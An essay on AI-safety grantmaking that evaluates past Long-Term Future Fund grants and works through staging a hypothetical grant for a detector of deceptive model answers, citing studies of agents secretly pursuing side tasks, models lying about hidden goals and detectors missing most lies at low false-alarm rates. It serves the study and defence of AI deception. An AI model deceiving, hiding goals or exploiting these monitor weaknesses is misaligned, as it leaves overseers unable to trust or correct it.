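Forecasts cover only what somebody thought to predict. A retrospective evaluation examines what came of finished grants. *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees* (Sempere, 2021) evaluates 23 grants at least two years after the fund made them.

| Result | Grants | Money |
|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
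| Less successful than hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Unsuccessful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Too little information | 6 | $287,900 |

At least 48% of the grants therefore did as well as expected or better. The share could be as high as 74%, depending on how the six grants with too little information turned out. Those six had received over a third of the money. Sempere relied mostly on quick online searches. Following up on some grants showed that a few people with no visible results had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find, so an empty search doesn't prove that a grant failed.

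One of the successes was a $39,000 grant to Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI safety. His videos' average view count had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000. Sempere pointed out that the grant's value depends mainly on whether the videos produce researchers, donors or some wider change, which is much harder to measure.

Grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do much better than the others. That is a reason to start people on small grants, as happened with MATS, because otherwise only those who can afford to work unpaid will have a track record.

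Sempere kept most of the individual assessments private, partly because a mistaken one could harm someone who had taken a sensible risk. Some of the fund's members found them at least somewhat useful, but outsiders can't check them.

*Review of past grants* did name a grantee, for whom the same fund had approved $100,000 in July 2022 to make a video game explaining the difficulty of building an AI system that people can safely switch off. Almost two years later, the reviewer found no mention of the game online. In the discussion, the grant's evaluator said he probably wouldn't make the grant today, partly because of the missing results and partly because funding had been unusually plentiful in 2022. A fund that takes risks will have some failures, so one failure doesn't prove the decision was bad. But a smaller first payment for a playable prototype might have revealed the problem much more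 cheaply.

### A $600,000 proposal

In a staged grant, the funder pays for part of a project and releases the rest only if the team reaches an agreed milestone. An invented proposal shows what staging a grant can be worth and how it compares with paying for a review.

A team wants $600,000 over two years to build a detector of deceptive answers. Like the probe in earlier sections, it would read a model's internal activity, but it would look for statements that the model represents internally as false. The funder will call the project a success if, by the end of 2028, an AI company or a government evaluator regularly uses the detector and it catches deceptive answers that existing monitoring misses. The funder thinks this has a 20% chance and would be worth as much as $2.4 million of its usual grants, while any lesser result would be worth nothing.

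Funding the project outright would cost $600,000 and bring an expected benefit of $480,000 (20% of $2.4 million). That is an expected loss of $120,000, so without more information the funder should say no.

To see what more information would be worth, imagine 100 proposals like this one, of which 20 are good (they would succeed if funded) and 80 are bad.

**With a review.** For $10,000 per proposal, specialists approve 70% of the good projects and 30% of the bad ones.

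1. They approve 14 good projects and 24 bad ones, 38 in all.
2. The reviews cost $1 million and the 38 grants cost $22.8 million.
3. The 14 successes are worth $33.6 million.
4. The net gain is $9.8 million, or $98,000 per proposal.

With a first stage, the funder first pays each team $100,000 of its $600,000, then tests the result. The test passes 80% of the good projects and 20% of the bad ones.

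1. It passes 16 good projects and 16 bad ones.
2. The first stages cost $10 million, and the remaining $500,000 for each of the 32 projects comes to $16 million.
3. The 16 successes are worth $38.4 million.
4. The net gain is $12.4 million, or $124,000 per proposal.

**With both.** The funder reviews every proposal and pays for a first stage only if the reviewers approve.

1. The reviewers approve 14 good projects and 24 bad ones, as before.
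2. If the test's errors are independent of the reviewers', it passes 80% of the 14 and 20% of the 24, or 11.2 good projects and 4.8 bad ones.
3. The reviews cost $1 million, the 38 first stages $3.8 million and the 16 second stages $8 million.
4. The successes are worth about $26.9 million, so the net gain is about $14.1 million, or $141,000 per proposal.

Using both is the best choice on these numbers, even though it turns away almost nine of the 20 good projects. Running the first stage before the review would reduce the gain to about $86,000, because the funder would pay for 100 first stages instead of 38.

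The $141,000 gain also depends on the test's errors being independent of the reviewers' errors. Suppose every bad project that could pass the test also fools the reviewers, perhaps because both rely on the same examples. Then 16 bad projects get through instead of 4.8. If the results for good projects are still independent, the gain falls to about $85,000, less than the first stage would give alone. The funder should therefore design a test that doesn't repeat what the reviewers checked.

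### When a review is worthless

A $10,000 review is worth paying for only if it could change the decision. Without a first stage, the funder needs at least a 25% chance of success to justify spending $600,000 on a project worth $2.4 million if it succeeds. The reviewers' approval raises the chance from 20% to 37%, and their rejection lowers it to 10%, so the review determines whether the funder makes the grant. If the chance had started at 10%, approval would raise it only to 21%, and the funder would still decline. If it had started at 50%, the funder would make the grant even after a rejection, which would lower the chance only to 30%.

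A review also adds little if the reviewers approve bad projects almost as often as good ones. If they approved 70% of good projects and 60% of bad ones, their approval would raise the chance that a project is good from 20% to only 23%.

The next table shows the expected gain per proposal for different starting chances of success, assuming the funder always follows the results of the checks it pays for.

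| Chance of success | Fund outright | Review only | First stage only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −$480,000 | −$118,000 | −$119,000 | −$17,000 |
| 10% | −$360,000 | −$46,000 | −$38,000 | $35,000 |
| 20% | −$120,000 | $98,000 | $124,000 | $141,000 |
| 30% | $120,000 | $242,000 | $286,000 | $246,000 |
| 60% | $840,000 | $674,000 | $772,000 | $562,000 |

At a 5% chance, the funder should decline without paying for anything, and at 60% it should fund the project outright. Using both checks is best from about 7% to 23%, so the funder doesn't need to know whether the true chance is 10% or 20%. From about 23% to 51%, a first stage alone is best.

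A review's value depends on the funder's other options. This review is worth up to $108,000 to a funder that has to pay the whole $600,000 at once, but only about $27,000 to one that can stage the grant. With staging, the funder would catch many of the same bad projects during the first stage.

### Questions about the detector

The funder should first find out what the $600,000 would add to existing work. *Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, October 2026) reported the strongest recent results for detectors of this kind. The researchers trained the detectors on 163,016 varied transcripts, which they have published. When AI agents secretly pursued a second task, the best detector scored 98.7% on AUROC, the chance that a detector ranks a randomly chosen bad example above a randomly chosen innocent one. The best monitor that read only the agents' actions scored 97.7%, compared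 with 50% for guessing.

In another test, two models gave the same answer, that they had no hidden goal. This was true for one and a lie for the other. The detector caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials. Hollinsworth and colleagues acknowledge that most of their training data is artificial and that they don't try to detect statements that are true but misleading. The funder can ask the applicant, "What will your detector catch that theirs misses?"

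A detector with a high AUROC can still miss most lies when few false alarms are allowed. One in *AgentDecept* (2026) had an AUROC of 97.9%, but it caught only 57% of the runs in which an agent had falsified something when false alarms were allowed on 2% of neutral turns, and 19% when they were allowed on 1%. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) tested six detectors on Liars' Bench, a collection of lies and honest answers from open models. With false alarms on 1% of honest answers, none caught even half the lies on any model. Some mainly recognised the wording of "I do not know", whether or not the model knew the answer. So the funder should ask, "How many lies does your detector catch at a 1% false-alarm rate, and can it tell a lie from an honest answer in the same words?"

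It should also ask which kinds of lie the team will leave out of the training data. Kumar (2026) found in *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* that detectors were almost perfect on examples like their training data. On other kinds of deception they often did no better than guessing, and one scored only 15%. Training on varied writing styles made them reliable on new styles, so narrow training data was at least part of the problem.

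A harder question is how the team knows its examples are lies. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, explain that a model told to deceive may only be playing a role, or the prompt may change what the model believes, so its false answer is honest. They doubt that any current method of collecting examples fully solves this. An applicant who can answer the question for one kind of lie and admits uncertainty about the others is more believable than one who sees no difficulty.

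The reviewers should see the applicant's answers and then answer these questions separately:

1. If a useless detector passed our first-stage test, what would be the likeliest reason?
2. Read 20 of the team's examples. How many would you call lies, and how many might be role-play or a changed belief?
3. Which of the team's answers convinced you least, and what evidence would settle it?
4. How likely is the team, in per cent, to reach the milestone by the deadline?

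If a 1% false-alarm rate would produce more alarms than a company's monitoring staff could investigate, the milestone needs to be stricter.

### The milestone and two forecasts

The first $100,000 pays for the team to build a working version of the detector by 30 June 2027. Outsiders then test it on 400 lies and 2,000 honest answers that the team has never seen. The lies include at least two kinds that were missing from the training data, and some have the same wording as honest answers in the set. The team has to set the detector's threshold before the test.

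To pass, the detector must catch at least half the lies and flag no more than 1% of the honest answers (20 of 2,000). With the same limit on false alarms, it must also catch more lies than both a detector trained on Hollinsworth and colleagues' data and a monitor that reads only the text. The set needs this many honest answers because with only 100, one extra false alarm could decide the result.

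After a favourable review, the grantmaker might write down these two forecasts:

| Probability | Claim | Date |
|---|---|---|
| 42% | The detector will pass the test described above | 30 June 2027 |
| 29% | An AI company or government evaluator will be using the detector regularly, and will confirm that it caught a lie its other monitoring had missed | 31 December 2028 |

Both probabilities come from the earlier numbers. The reviewers approve 38 of every 100 projects. Of those 38, 16 (42%) pass the test, and 11.2 (29%) pass and go on to succeed. A grantmaker who is 80% sure that the team will pass must believe that the team is better, or the test easier, than the calculation assumed, and should redo the calculation. If the detector passes, the second probability rises to 70%. The grantmaker should record that as a new forecast and keep the old one, so that a colleague can score both.

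### What staging costs

Staging can slow a project down and make hiring harder. The team may have to stop work while the funder decides on the next stage. It also can't promise anyone a two-year job, and a good engineer with another offer may not accept a six-month contract. If staging reduced the value of success by more than about 16%, the funder would do better to rely on the review and pay the whole sum at once. If one good team in five failed because someone left, and spent its money anyway, the loss would be as great as a 20% fall in the value of success.

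The funder can reduce this insecurity by promising an answer within a month of the test and paying the team in the meantime. An extra $20,000 for each team in the first stage would add at most $7,600 to the average cost per proposal, because only 38 of the 100 proposals reach that stage.

A milestone can also distort the work. The team might tune its detector to the kinds of lie it expects in the test and neglect the ones that matter to a company. If this let half of the bad projects pass instead of a fifth, a first stage without a review would be worth only $4,000. The outsiders should therefore keep their examples secret from the team, and the funder should let the team propose a different milestone if early results show that the original was wrong. A team that reaches a dead end after three months of honest work should be able to say so and keep the rest of the $100,000 to finish its write-up,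 because otherwise it has a strong incentive to hide the problem until the test.

The funder also has to be willing to stop. ARIA planned to give £18 million to one organisation to develop machine-learning methods for Safeguarded AI, a programme that aims to give AI systems verifiable safety guarantees. In the first of two phases, ARIA paid up to five teams to spend three and a half months writing full proposals, according to its *Safeguarded AI*. The second phase would have funded the winner.

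In November 2025, ARIA cancelled the second phase. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), programme director David Dalrymple explains that AI had improved faster than he expected, so he thought many of the methods would soon exist without ARIA's money. He already believed ARIA would probably choose none of the teams. But applications were about to close, and until a colleague asked, "What if we just stop it right now?", he hadn't thought of calling off the selection.

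Staging kept the £18 million free for other work, although the teams had spent months on proposals that ARIA would never fund. No milestone would have prompted the decision, because the reason to stop came from outside the project. A funder can use the grant agreement to set a date, before the second payment, for reviewing whether the project is still worth doing, even if the team has done everything it promised.
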